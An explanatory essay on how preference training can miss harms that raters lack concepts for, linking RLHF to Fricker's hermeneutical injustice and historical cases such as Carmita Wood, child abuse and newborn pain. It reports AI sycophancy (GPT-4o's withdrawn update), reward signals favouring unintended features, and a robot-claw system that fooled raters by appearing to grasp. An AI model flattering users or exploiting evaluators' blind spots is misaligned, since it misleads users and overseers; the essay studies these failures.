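# Harms human raters cannot perceive and so feedback cannot correct

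## How preference training works and how a rater can miss a harm

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. After this stage, a model reproduces whatever the writing contained, including abuse and errors. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of the answers that people, or models used in place of people, judge better. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

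Preference training depends on raters to tell good answers from bad ones. Some raters are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. Sometimes they cannot tell the difference, because an answer may contain a harm, or cause one later, that they do not recognise when rating it. Training works from their ratings, so it may not correct such a harm.

### From two answers to an updated model

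Suppose a user writes that her sister has forgotten her birthday for the second year in a row, and asks what to text back. The model produces two answers. Answer A calls the sister a narcissist, tells the user she deserves better, and supplies a cutting message, ready to paste, that it advises sending tonight. Answer B says the silence could have several explanations, asks what the user wants to happen between them, and offers a mild draft she can edit. A rater reads both and picks the one that seems better.

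The rater might click on A because it takes the user's side, is complete, and requires nothing more of her. However, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, classed verdicts and scripts like A's as having disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but in some of them people sent messages the model had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

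*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes preference training in four steps. First, raters rank possible answers by some criterion. Second, if several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer and is fitted to score the answers raters chose higher than the ones they passed over. Fourth, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If enough raters preferred answers like A, the updated model will take sides faster and write more scripts. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the original model directly on the comparisons, but this changes little here because the information about good and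 bad answers still comes from those comparisons.

The reward model receives pairs of answers and the rater's choice between them, but not the rater's reasons. Anything the chosen answers tend to have in common can therefore raise the score, including features no rater cared about. The reward model then scores answers that no person has read.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a reward favouring something nobody had asked for. OpenAI used a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, that signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers given without that personality, partly because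 developers had reused model-written answers as training examples. A harm that happens to accompany something well rewarded could presumably spread the same way, and it would be harder to notice than an unusual word.

### The signals developers use now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the methods for making general-purpose models helpful and harmless as relying mainly on human feedback, and calls people's positive feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour". The classic way to collect this feedback is to pay people to compare model responses. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

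Users contribute too, though neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's training summary states how much weight thumbs ratings carry relative to everything else. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model, chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, subject to their settings, but does not specify whether their ratings serve as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that thumbs data formed an extra reward signal in an earlier update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users more than was warranted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), users'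 preference rates also help to train the router that decides which model handles a question.

Models also do some of the judging. In January 2026 Anthropic said that Claude uses the company's constitution, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have, to rank possible responses for training later versions. People write the principles, but Coyne notes that the model learns what the words in them mean from the text it was first trained on, so it may have a poor grasp of concepts that people rarely write about.

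For mathematics and code, developers can also use a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the example of Seed1.5 Thinking, a model whose developers used verifiers where they could and a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons for open-ended tasks. No verifier can check whether a birthday text will damage a family's relationships. The same survey observes that mixing signals improves coverage only when the components fail in different ways. That condition may not hold for unrecognised harms, because paid workers, users and models trained on human text could all lack the same concept.

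### The argument in premises

The worry about missing concepts can be put as a short argument:

1. Training penalises only what lowers an answer's score.
2. The score comes from ratings.
3. A rater without the concept of a harm does not mark an answer down for it.
4. So training does not penalise that harm.

Premise 1 is close to a description of how the method works, except that a harm can become rarer by accident when it occurs alongside something raters dislike. If cruel scripts also tend to be badly written, training against bad writing will remove some cruelty. The stronger claim, that training may *reward* an unrecognised harm, also requires the harm to occur alongside something raters like. Answer A is a plausible example, since its verdict on the sister is also what makes it feel loyal.

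The second premise is only partly true of current models. Written principles and verifiers supply some of the score, and developers can write a principle against a harm that no rater would have noticed, provided they think of the harm first.

Premise 3 most needs testing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that RLHF rests on the strong assumptions that raters recognise good performance and that reward models faithfully represent what raters prefer. Under Premise 3, the first assumption fails for one class of cases. Even a perfectly faithful reward model would not help in those cases, because it would reproduce the raters' omission.

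Raters may mark down a harm even when they have no concept for it, because people often recoil from things they cannot name. Before the GPT-4o update went out, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, without identifying sycophancy as the problem. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, collected comments from people rating the safety of AI-generated images and found many that amounted to little more than "weird" or "just odd", often about distorted bodies and faces. If such unease lowers a rating, training will push against whatever caused it, even if nobody has the concept.

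It is unclear how much vague unease helps a rater, because it is easy to overrule when the answer is otherwise attractive. OpenAI launched the update despite such unease because test results were good and users liked it. A rater may also be uneasy about something related to the harm rather than the harm itself. If a rater disliked Answer A for its rudeness, for example, training would produce a politer script with the same verdict.

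It seems better to read premise 3 as a matter of degree, so that raters who lack the concept of a harm mark it down less often, or less heavily, than raters who have the concept. The weaker conclusion is that training penalises the harm too little. This version is still worrying, and it has the advantage that an experiment could refute it.

### Five reasons a harm escapes a rating

A missing concept is only one explanation for a harm that goes unpenalised. At least four others produce the same data. The birthday text can illustrate them all:

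1. The rater lacks the concept. It has never occurred to the rater that letting someone else decide what you think of your sister could be a loss, so Answer A is simply more helpful.
2. The rater has the concept but not the information. The rater knows that verdicts on absent people can be unfair, but not that the sister spent that week in hospital.
3. The harm appears only later, or only across many answers. One scripted text does little damage; after the fiftieth, the user cannot write to her family without help.
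4. The rater notices the harm and the form has no place for it. The form asks about violence, sexual content and factual errors, and the rater's objection is none of these.
5. The rater notices the harm and does not mind. The rater can see that Answer A flatters the user, and likes it the better for that.

Each of these needs a different repair, and a repair aimed at the wrong one will mostly waste effort.

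*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes experiences that others misunderstand or fail to recognise because no shared concept fits them, and names transgender people as a group that has often faced this. When raters lack the concept they need to recognise a harm, developers can teach it to them or recruit people who already have it. According to Coyne, if the aim is to find harms, recruiting a wide range of raters matters more than matching the makeup of the population, since often only people in a given position can anticipate how something will hurt them.

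Ordinary quality control can filter out the judgments of raters who notice harms that others miss. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained using human rankings, the researchers provisionally rejected candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater with one concept the researchers lacked would rarely fall below that threshold, but a rater who saw a good deal that they did not might well. A majority vote can then override the judgments of such raters who are accepted.

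Missing information is a different problem, which teaching raters concepts does not solve. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the standard example, in which researchers in 2017 trained a system to control a robot claw using the judgments of people who watched it from a single camera angle. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping something it had never touched. The raters presumably all knew what grasping was. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

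Even a well-informed expert comparing one pair of answers may find nothing to object to when a harm is delayed or cumulative. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. Only a count across ChatGPT's output showed that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Some social harms also develop slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a change over time in how people experience other people, which can't be measured by a rating made seconds after reading an answer. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets record short-term preferences. Following up with people weeks later, or auditing answers in bulk, would address this.

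When the rating form is at fault, raters have already noticed the harm, but the developer discards what they know. Wang and colleagues had 637 raters judge whether images were biased, sexually explicit or violent. In optional comments, raters described fear, sadness and disgust, sometimes about images they had judged not harmful. Adding a category or an open field to the form helps. The form in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), another image-rating project, let raters choose "other harmful content" or a conflict with other values, and then required them to explain in a text box. But an explanation changes the model only if someone turns it into a score. The crudest form, in which raters simply pick the better answer, has an advantage because they can act on any objection, named or unnamed, whereas a list of categories can exclude it.

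Other raters see the harm and accept it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a study in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people were especially likely to say they chose it because it understood them best, while how often people cited the most useful advice did not differ by which AI they had chosen. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found a clear preference for unconditional validation, despite its effects on users' judgment. Better rating forms and better-informed raters may not change this preference.

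How developers should respond depends on the role of raters, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. If raters merely extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, the designers may overrule them freely. If raters are a source of evidence about what is harmful, their taste for flattery is poor evidence, and developers should look for better evidence. But if raters have some authority to decide how a model behaves because they represent the public, overruling them needs a separate justification. Developers seldom state which role they intend.

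### Why studies often cannot tell the reasons apart

Raters give the same thumbs-up whether they missed a harm or saw it and approved. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. They reason that if this potential were "salient and aversive" to users, the ratings should reflect it. The finding does not show whether users failed to notice the potential or noticed it and did not mind.

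Perhaps people do object to a harm once they notice it. Conversations in which users had visibly taken on false beliefs still scored above the baseline, while those in which users had acted against their own values scored well below it. This is weak evidence, because the markers the researchers used to identify the latter conversations often included expressions of regret, and users who regret what they did are likely to give low ratings anyway.

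A related difficulty affects *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026), an experiment that gave one model four different sets of instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree at almost any cost. People who used the accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. This doesn't establish that they prefer agreement to truth, because the ratings come from separate chats about matters such as a four-day working week, and many participants may never have met an error. They could have missed errors, forgiven them, or simply disliked the accurate version's manner, which would involve no harm.

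Separating the reasons requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Researchers could teach some raters the concept, give others the missing facts and give others a free text box, then ask everyone what they had noticed. If ratings of the harmful answer fall once people learn the concept, they probably lacked the concept. If people can point to the harm and still choose the answer, they don't mind the harm, or mind it less than they like the rest of the answer. This matters because a developer who teaches raters a concept they already had will see no change in the ratings, and could easily conclude that there was no harm.

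## How a missing concept hides a harm

The claim that people can suffer a harm without having a concept for it comes mainly from feminist philosophy. Most discussions start with Carmita Wood, who in 1974 could not explain to a benefits office why she had left her job.

### Carmita Wood's claim for benefits

Wood, a Black single mother, started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became its first female administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023), drawing on two histories of the period, reports that he would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand in her line of sight and jiggle his hand suggestively in his pocket. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy, 2023) adds that he once cornered her in a lift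 and kissed her. By 1974 the stress had given Wood chronic pain in her arm, which several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned.

New York's Department of Labor paid benefits to people who had resigned only if it accepted their reason for leaving. When an official asked Wood for her reason, she was "at a loss to describe the hateful episodes", in the words of Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement. She said only that her reasons were personal. The department denied her claim and then her appeal.

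In 1975 Wood took her story to Lin Farley, a former colleague who ran a feminist consciousness-raising group, where women compared their experiences. Every woman present had been through something similar, and none had told anyone before. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. Someone suggested "sexual harassment". One member later recalled, "Instantly we agreed. That's what it was." The transcript of the meeting, *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), includes testimony from Wood, three waitresses, a factory shop steward, a secretary and an assistant professor.

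### Fricker's account

Wood's case is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's main example of what she calls hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation). In 2007 she defined it as the wrong of "having some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of hermeneutical marginalisation. In 2017 she and Katharine Jenkins described it as happening when someone is "frustrated in an attempt to render a significant social experience intelligible", to herself or to others, and hermeneutical marginalisation is a significant cause. An experience is significant in this sense if the person has an interest in its being understood, as Wood did because her income depended on it.

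A group is hermeneutically marginalised when its members have a subordinate role, or none, in the activities that produce and spread interpretations of social life. Fricker's examples are journalism, politics, academia and law, all of which men dominated in Wood's time. People try hardest to understand what it serves them to understand. It did not serve men to have a name for what the professor was doing, so nobody in a position to spread such a name had done so.

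The 2007 definition describes a standing condition, while the 2017 one describes a failed attempt to understand. In *Speak No Evil*, Beverley treats the attempt as essential, so someone who isn't currently trying to make sense of an experience may be marginalised but is not yet suffering the injustice. Most raters are judging answers written for someone else, not trying to explain something that happened to them. A rating that misses a harm is therefore not usually a hermeneutical injustice in the 2017 sense, although the same hermeneutical gap may cause both. A gap can also have an innocent cause, such as the harm being new. This makes no difference to training, because innocent and unjust gaps produce the same ratings. But marginalisation still helps predict where gaps are likely, which is in harms to people who have had little say in how others describe the world.

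Wood could still have said that the professor made her uncomfortable. Clanchy explains that this would not have helped because an official in 1974 was unlikely to conclude from that description that she had suffered a serious wrong and deserved benefits. The official might well have concluded this if she had said "he sexually harassed me". On this view, a concept fits if it leads the listener to the conclusions that matter.

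The same thing can happen to someone who fully understands the situation. Another of Fricker's examples is Joe, in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who telephones the police about a man who is stalking him in order to convert him. Working from a fixed list of questions, the officer asks whether the man has hurt, threatened or blackmailed him. Joe answers no each time, and the officer concludes that it is not a police matter. Fricker (2016), *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, describes the problem as there being "no appropriate box to tick". A rater is in much the same position when the rating form has no place for a good objection.

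### What the critics changed

Fricker originally held that Wood could not make sense of the harassment even to herself. Clanchy notes that several philosophers, including Rebecca Mason and Nora Berenstain, find this hard to reconcile with the fact that Wood then looked for a feminist group, since someone with no idea that she had been wronged as a woman would not obviously do that. In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain also objects that women of colour had been theorising sexual harassment for as long as they had been experiencing it, so a story in which the concept first appears in Ithaca in 1975 leaves out the people who already had it.

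*Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (1975), a contemporary press release from Working Women United, the organisation that took up Wood's case, also fits Fricker's version badly. According to the release, the ruling against Wood held that sexual harassment and its painful physical effects were not good cause for leaving a job. The campaigners may have supplied the phrase "sexual harassment". But if their summary is roughly right, somebody deciding the claim had heard what happened and thought it didn't count as good cause.

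Fricker replies that Wood found the treatment upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, and also knew that these words did not capture it. That seems compatible with part of the criticism. Wood could have known that this man was wronging her, well enough to seek help, without recognising it as a kind of treatment that waitresses and professors also faced. Fricker's reply does not answer Berenstain's historical point, which has a direct consequence for preference training. If no one in a pool of raters objects to an answer, the developer has learned something about that pool, but people outside it may have had the relevant concept for decades.

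Other critics focused on the listener rather than the person harmed. Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), introduced the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for the refusal of people in dominant positions to adopt concepts that marginalised groups have developed. Falbo's *Hermeneutical Injustice* (2022) summarises Kristie Dotson's related idea of contributory injustice, which covers people who keep using prejudiced concepts when more accurate ones are available to them. Fricker normally treats the uncomprehending listener as innocent, but the listeners in these cases are at fault, and explaining the concept to them again is unlikely to help.

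Fricker accepts that such refusals happen, but distinguishes them from ignorance that involves no missing concept. Her example is the absence of Black soldiers from British films about the Second World War. White audiences forgot that these soldiers had existed, but they had every concept they needed to understand the fact. Of the five reasons given earlier, the one that applies here is a lack of information.

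It matters who has a concept and who lacks it. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) distinguishes six arrangements. In all six, the concept is missing from the shared stock, which Goetze, following Fricker, takes to contain only the concepts that all groups have in common.

| Goetze's name | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Wood, on Fricker's telling |
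| Isolation | The person affected, alone | The last member of a culture, whose neighbours do not grasp what hunting means to him |
| Separation | Another group, but neither the person affected nor her own group | Wendy Sanford, depressed after giving birth, before feminists told her about postpartum depression |
| Ghettoization | The person affected and her own group | Black migrants to post-war Britain who understood themselves as citizens, when white Britons were debating whether to accept them |
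| Exportation | The person affected and another group, but not her own | Sanford, as Goetze imagines her, trying to explain the diagnosis to her conservative husband |
| Obstruction | The person affected, her own group and some others | The same diagnosis once it has spread, meeting people who still resist it |

Sanford, an upper-class Republican, blamed herself for her depression, and her husband agreed. The people who could have explained it to her were activists she had little in common with. So one group can suffer a harm that a different group understands.

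Falbo questions the assumption, shared by most of these writers, that something must be missing. She discusses Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman. Everyone involved had the concept of a rapist. But people tend to picture rapists as strangers and monsters, and Turner fitted another concept, the "golden boy", so well that it was harder to see him as a rapist. His father wrote to the judge about the inner strength that competitive swimming had given his son. Falbo concludes that a distorting concept can keep people from applying an accurate one they already have. If so, supplying new concepts will sometimes achieve little until people also revise or give up old ones.

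Beverley would not call this a hermeneutical gap, because Fricker's account requires that a concept be missing, whereas a confusing surplus of concepts is a failure of belief. The distinction matters to philosophers because it determines the kind of injustice, but it makes little difference to preference training, since raters will choose the same answer whether they never had the concept or had it crowded out.

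### Four situations for raters

If preference training had existed in 1974, a secretary might have told a model that her boss kept finding reasons to touch her, and asked how to keep things pleasant at work. One answer might advise her to laugh it off, dress more plainly and avoid being alone with him. Another might tell her that she has done nothing to cause this, and suggest keeping a note of each incident and asking colleagues whether they have had the same trouble. The critics' corrections suggest four ways raters could come to prefer the first answer.

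If nobody has the concept, raters compare the answers on whatever else they can see, such as tact and practicality, and the first answer does well because it is easy to follow and upsets no one. If Berenstain is right, some people did have the concept in 1974, and cases where nobody has it may be rare. They seem most likely when the harm is new.

The people who suffer the harm may have the concept when the raters do not. Some secretaries know exactly what the boss is doing and how the first answer will hurt the woman who follows it, but none of them are raters. The missing judgment exists, but the developer has failed to collect it. Sanford's case is similar, except that the people who could supply the judgment are not the ones suffering.

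Raters may instead apply a misleading concept. If they read the letter as a complaint about flirting, or about a boss with an odd sense of humour, the first answer is reasonable advice. This is in one way worse than having no concept, because a rater who thinks the letter is about flirting doesn't feel the puzzlement that might prompt a second look.

Finally, raters may know the concept but reject it. They may have heard of sexual harassment but think the term is an exaggeration, or distrust the people who use it. This differs slightly from seeing a harm and not minding it, because these raters would deny that the first answer harms the secretary.

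A more diverse pool of raters helps mainly when the people harmed, or some other group, have a concept that the current raters lack, because recruiting then adds missing judgments. If nobody has the concept, recruiting cannot supply it, though some recruits may have relevant experience. If a misleading concept is widespread, people from the harmed group may well share it, as Sanford shared the view that her depression was a personal failing. If the existing raters reject the concept, new recruits will disagree with them without changing their minds, so the result depends on how the developer combines the votes. Coyne calls a process self-defeating if it selects raters to represent different kinds of harm and then averages their judgments away.

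Sanford's case also suggests recruiting raters for what they know as well as who they are. In the 1960s, a developer trying to catch bad advice about postpartum depression would have done better with a few feminist health activists than with a large sample of new mothers.

### Unease before there is a word

Premise 3, that a rater without the concept of a harm does not mark an answer down for it, already looked too simple, and Wood's history is a strong counterexample. Even if Fricker is right about what Wood understood, Wood had a pain in her arm, had asked to work elsewhere and had given up her income before anyone in the group suggested a name for what had happened to her.

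*Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice* (Fürst, 2023) argues that a person in this position still has a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of an experience in terms of what it is like to undergo it. She needs no vocabulary to acquire one, only to have the experience and pay attention to it. She cannot simply pass the concept on to others, but she can compare the experience with feelings that have names, such as intimidation, and describe what brings it on. A listener who has been through the same thing may then recognise it, and the two come to share a concept of what that sort of behaviour feels like. They arrive only afterwards at a public concept, which people who have never had the experience can also learn. Wood's meeting with Farley's group fits this sequence well.

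A person must have had an experience to have the phenomenal concept of it. A rater who once worked for such a man may reject the advice to laugh it off, and rate the answer lower, without being able to say why. A rater who has never been in that position has no reason to mark down a polite answer. The premise that raters cannot perceive the harm is therefore more nearly true of onlookers than of people who have suffered it, and most raters will be onlookers to most harms.

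Philosophers may have paid too little attention to this kind of knowledge. *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?* (2025) notes that work on interpretive resources often focuses on words, concepts and styles of communication, and asks whether hermeneutical injustice has to be a matter of language.

Still, unease can push a rating the wrong way. Sanford blamed her distress on her own failings, so she might have given a high rating to an answer that told her to try harder. Unease may also vary from person to person. Goetze recalls Wittgenstein's argument that someone who invents a private term cannot be sure of applying it to the same thing each time, because nobody else can check. If different raters recoil from different features of an answer, or the same rater recoils unpredictably, the answers they mark down will have little in common for a reward model to learn. The signal is useful to the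 extent that many people react against the same thing. The women in Ithaca discovered that they did only by talking to each other, but raters usually work alone.

### Whether a unanimous rating can be wrong

Suppose that every rater in 1974, including women who had worked for such men, had preferred the advice to laugh it off. It seems natural to call them all mistaken, but whether they were depends on which of Coyne's three roles the developer wanted them to fill. If a rating merely records what someone prefers, it is not clear what they could have been mistaken about.

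When raters judge on the designers' behalf, a rating is wrong if the designers would have judged differently. Designers who also lacked the concept would have agreed with the raters, so by that standard nobody made an error. But Coyne allows that the designers may want their model to avoid what is really harmful, whatever they currently believe about it. In that case, a rating is wrong if it misjudges the actual harm, and the designers can be wrong too.

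The unanimous rating would have been excellent evidence of what people in 1974 considered acceptable but misleading evidence of harm, and asking more people would have made it worse. The usual argument for large pools of raters is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if people judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. If each person is more likely to be wrong, however, enlarging the group makes its majority more likely to be wrong. For example, if each rater has a 40% chance of picking the less harmful answer, the majority in a group of three will pick it about 35% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 only about 2% of the time. A missing concept could push every rater's chances below one half at once.

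When raters have authority, their choice can be mistaken and still binding, just as a properly passed law can be a bad one. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". They have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Even then, their decisions must reflect a reasonable view of what harm is.

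Coyne would choose between the roles based on the question being asked. Whether an answer about a drug dose is correct does not depend on anyone's opinion, so raters provide evidence. Whether a phrase is offensive depends largely on what a community thinks. Where reasonable people continue to disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, either the designers use their own judgment or the public has the authority to decide. Harms like Wood's do not fit neatly into any one of these categories. Her pain and lost income were facts in 1974, whatever people thought of them, but whether the professor's conduct counted as grounds for leaving a job depended partly on norms that people could dispute.

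The women in Farley's group give us one reason to think that the unanimous raters would have been wrong, and not merely different from later ones. They said "that's what it was". They believed they had recognised something that had been going on for years, not adopted a new preference about how professors should behave. This is not conclusive, since people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but it is what we would expect if a missing concept had been hiding a harm.

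However, later judgments are not always better. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The main results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of sixty choices each over up to two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not remember them. On average, people departed from their usual answer to the same choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

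Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. That could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired. A developer trying to align a model would want to follow a considered change of mind but ignore fatigue. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices which it was, and they regard this as a basic limitation of learning from choices alone. Models trained to predict people's choices also had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the participants who changed most than for the most stable participants.

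This study shows how much ratings can change even when nobody has learned a new moral concept, so it does not measure the kind of change that happened in Ithaca. If developers taught raters a concept and a tenth of their choices then changed, the cause might be ordinary drift. The developers would need a comparison group that had not had the lesson, and they would want to check whether the changes were concentrated on answers containing the harm.

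### The case for deferring to raters

Developers are not justified in overruling a unanimous rating merely because it could be wrong. They can easily claim that raters lack a concept, and the claim is hard to refute because they can treat any disagreement as proof that the raters have not understood. For example, a developer might say this about everyone who prefers an answer that takes the user's side against her sister. Some of those people may understand what it means to let a machine write to your family and still think that loyalty matters more.

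Fricker's own reasoning supports this suspicion. If people work hardest at the concepts that serve them, so do AI companies, which have a strong interest in how the public describes the harms of AI. A company that overrode a representative group of the public because of a concept few of them shared would be giving them a subordinate place in deciding what counts as harm, which is close to the definition of hermeneutical marginalisation. New concepts can also be bad. The distorting concepts that Falbo describes presumably seemed illuminating to the people who first used them.

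Coyne also argues from legitimacy. Treating raters as mere extensions of the designers risks elitism and paternalism, because a small, arbitrarily chosen group then decides how a widely used system behaves. When a decision affects many people who reasonably disagree about it, even those who would have chosen differently have a reason to accept it if a representative body made it.

This is a good argument for a presumption in favour of raters, but it has limits. A developer who has selected raters for agreement with the company cannot use it, since Coyne regards such selection as flatly inconsistent with treating raters as an authority. The argument is also weak when the harm falls on someone other than the rater, such as the sister, who does not get to rate the birthday text. Had such a model existed in 1974, the professor who harassed Wood might have asked it how to win over a reluctant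 assistant and given the reply a thumbs-up. Fricker suggests that he was himself unable to grasp the moral significance of what he was doing, but that would give him no right to decide whether it harmed her.

The correction in Wood's case came from women who had suffered the harm, not from experts who knew better than the people affected. The officials who rejected Wood's claim were deferring to common opinion. It is therefore much easier to defend overruling onlookers because the people harmed object to an answer than to defend letting a designer overrule those people.

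The presumption in favor of a rater's judgment is strongest when she is the person who could be harmed. If she has the concept needed to recognize the harm, knows the likely consequences and still prefers the answer, a developer needs a reason other than her ignorance to overrule her.

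## Harms that once had no name

Philosophers return to Wood's case because it is vivid, but it left few records from before the women found their phrase. Four other harms left many more: child abuse, newborns' pain during surgery, rape that victims did not call rape, and Long Covid. In each case, people had to judge whether someone was being harmed, much as a rater does, and for a while the usual judgment was wrong. The X-rays, hospital charts and survey answers from those periods show what evidence they had and what eventually changed their minds.

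### Child abuse

In 1946 the New York radiologist John Caffey described six infants with chronic subdural haematoma, a slow collection of blood between the brain and its outer covering. Their X-rays also showed 23 fractures of the long bones, some fresh, some healing and some healed. No parent had reported an accident that could explain them. Caffey concluded that only injury could have broken the bones, but he accused nobody. *From Pachymeningitis Hemorrhagica to Abusive Head Trauma*, a history of the subject by Berthold, Blangis and Greeley (2025), quotes him as writing, "The motive for denial has not been established."

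*What Are Some of the Presentations for Child Abuse and Neglect?* retells one such case. Doctors drained fluid from around a baby girl's brain every week until they sent her home. Four days later she came back with a bruised face and five fractures in her right leg. Her mother denied that anything had happened. The hospital kept the baby for five days, sent her home again and lost touch with her. This was normal care in New York in 1946. As late as 1963, McHenry and colleagues reported on 50 injured children at a Pittsburgh hospital, where junior doctors had first suspected almost every known disorder of the bones and blood. Five of the infants died, and others suffered further injuries after going home.

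Doctors had been seeing the same injuries for about a century. In 1856 the influential German pathologist Rudolf Virchow decided that the membranes found with this kind of bleeding came from inflammation, and named the condition accordingly. German-speaking doctors then spent decades looking for the infection. Berthold and colleagues describe an infant who had supposedly died after falling out of bed, with a bruised face, a swelling at the back of the head and blood over the brain. Doehle, the pathologist who examined the body, knew that the baby had had bronchitis. In 1890 he suggested that coughing had caused the bleeding, and that the bleeding had impaired the baby's movements and so caused the fall. In 1913 the Berlin paediatrician Oskar Rosenberg noticed that the condition was far more common in an orphanage than in private practice. He also recorded bruised faces, and concluded that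 it was a disease of institutions.

In France, Ambroise Tardieu published 32 cases of abused children in 1860, and in 24 of them he could attribute the injuries to the parents. He found the same blood over the brain and had no difficulty explaining it. Berthold and colleagues attribute the difference to what each side knew beforehand. Tardieu already knew the children had been abused, so he could learn what violence looked like inside the body. The German doctors could not learn this from their many cases because they didn't know the children's histories.

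Even in Germany some people had the right idea. A forensic pathologist named Lesser wrote in 1892 that the bleeding could result from "habitual abuse by cruel parents or caregivers", and that he had dissected four such children himself. After a colleague reviewed 5,998 autopsies in 1914, German pathologists stopped disputing that injury was the cause, but paediatricians continued to dispute it. One possible reason is that they depended on parents for an account of what had happened.

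In *The Battered-Child Syndrome* (1962), C. Henry Kempe, a paediatrician in Denver, and four colleagues explained that the history was missing because caregivers were hiding it. A mismatch between the story and the injuries, which had puzzled Caffey, became a reason to suspect abuse. According to Hektoen International (2022), 71 hospitals reported 302 suspected cases to Kempe's group in a single year; 33 of the children had died and 85 had permanent brain injuries.

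The name probably helped as much as the numbers. Kempe recalled in 1971 that he had spent the previous decade talking about child abuse and inflicted injury while few people paid attention. He said he chose the new phrase knowing it would make people angry. Four American states passed laws in 1963 requiring doctors to report suspected abuse, and by 1967 every state had such a law. In 2010 child protection agencies received 3.3 million reports and confirmed that 695,000 children had suffered maltreatment.

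These figures do not show that abuse became more common after 1962. Nobody had counted it properly before then, and the category had since grown to include much more than broken bones. About 78% of the children confirmed as victims in 2010 had suffered neglect, while confirmed physical and sexual abuse had fallen by more than half since 1990. When a harm gets a name, reports of it rise for reasons that have little to do with how common it is.

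### Pain in newborn babies

Many doctors who operated on newborns in the 1980s doubted that newborns could feel pain. The review *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988; first published in 1987) traces this doubt to several arguments. Early studies had found that babies responded to pinpricks with diffuse movements, which researchers took to mean that the cortex was not involved. Other arguments were that babies would not remember the pain, that their nerves had much less myelin (the fatty sheath that speeds up signals) than adult nerves, and that evolution had perhaps given them a high pain threshold to protect them during birth.

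Doctors therefore often operated on newborns, especially premature ones, with little or no anaesthesia. According to *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988), doctors also worried about the side effects of anaesthetics, so they commonly gave newborns only nitrous oxide, which is a weak anaesthetic, with oxygen and a muscle relaxant. A muscle relaxant such as curare paralyses the body but does not relieve pain. Newborns cannot say that something hurts, and paralysed newborns cannot cry, grimace or pull away either, so the drug removed the only behaviour that might have shown they were in pain.

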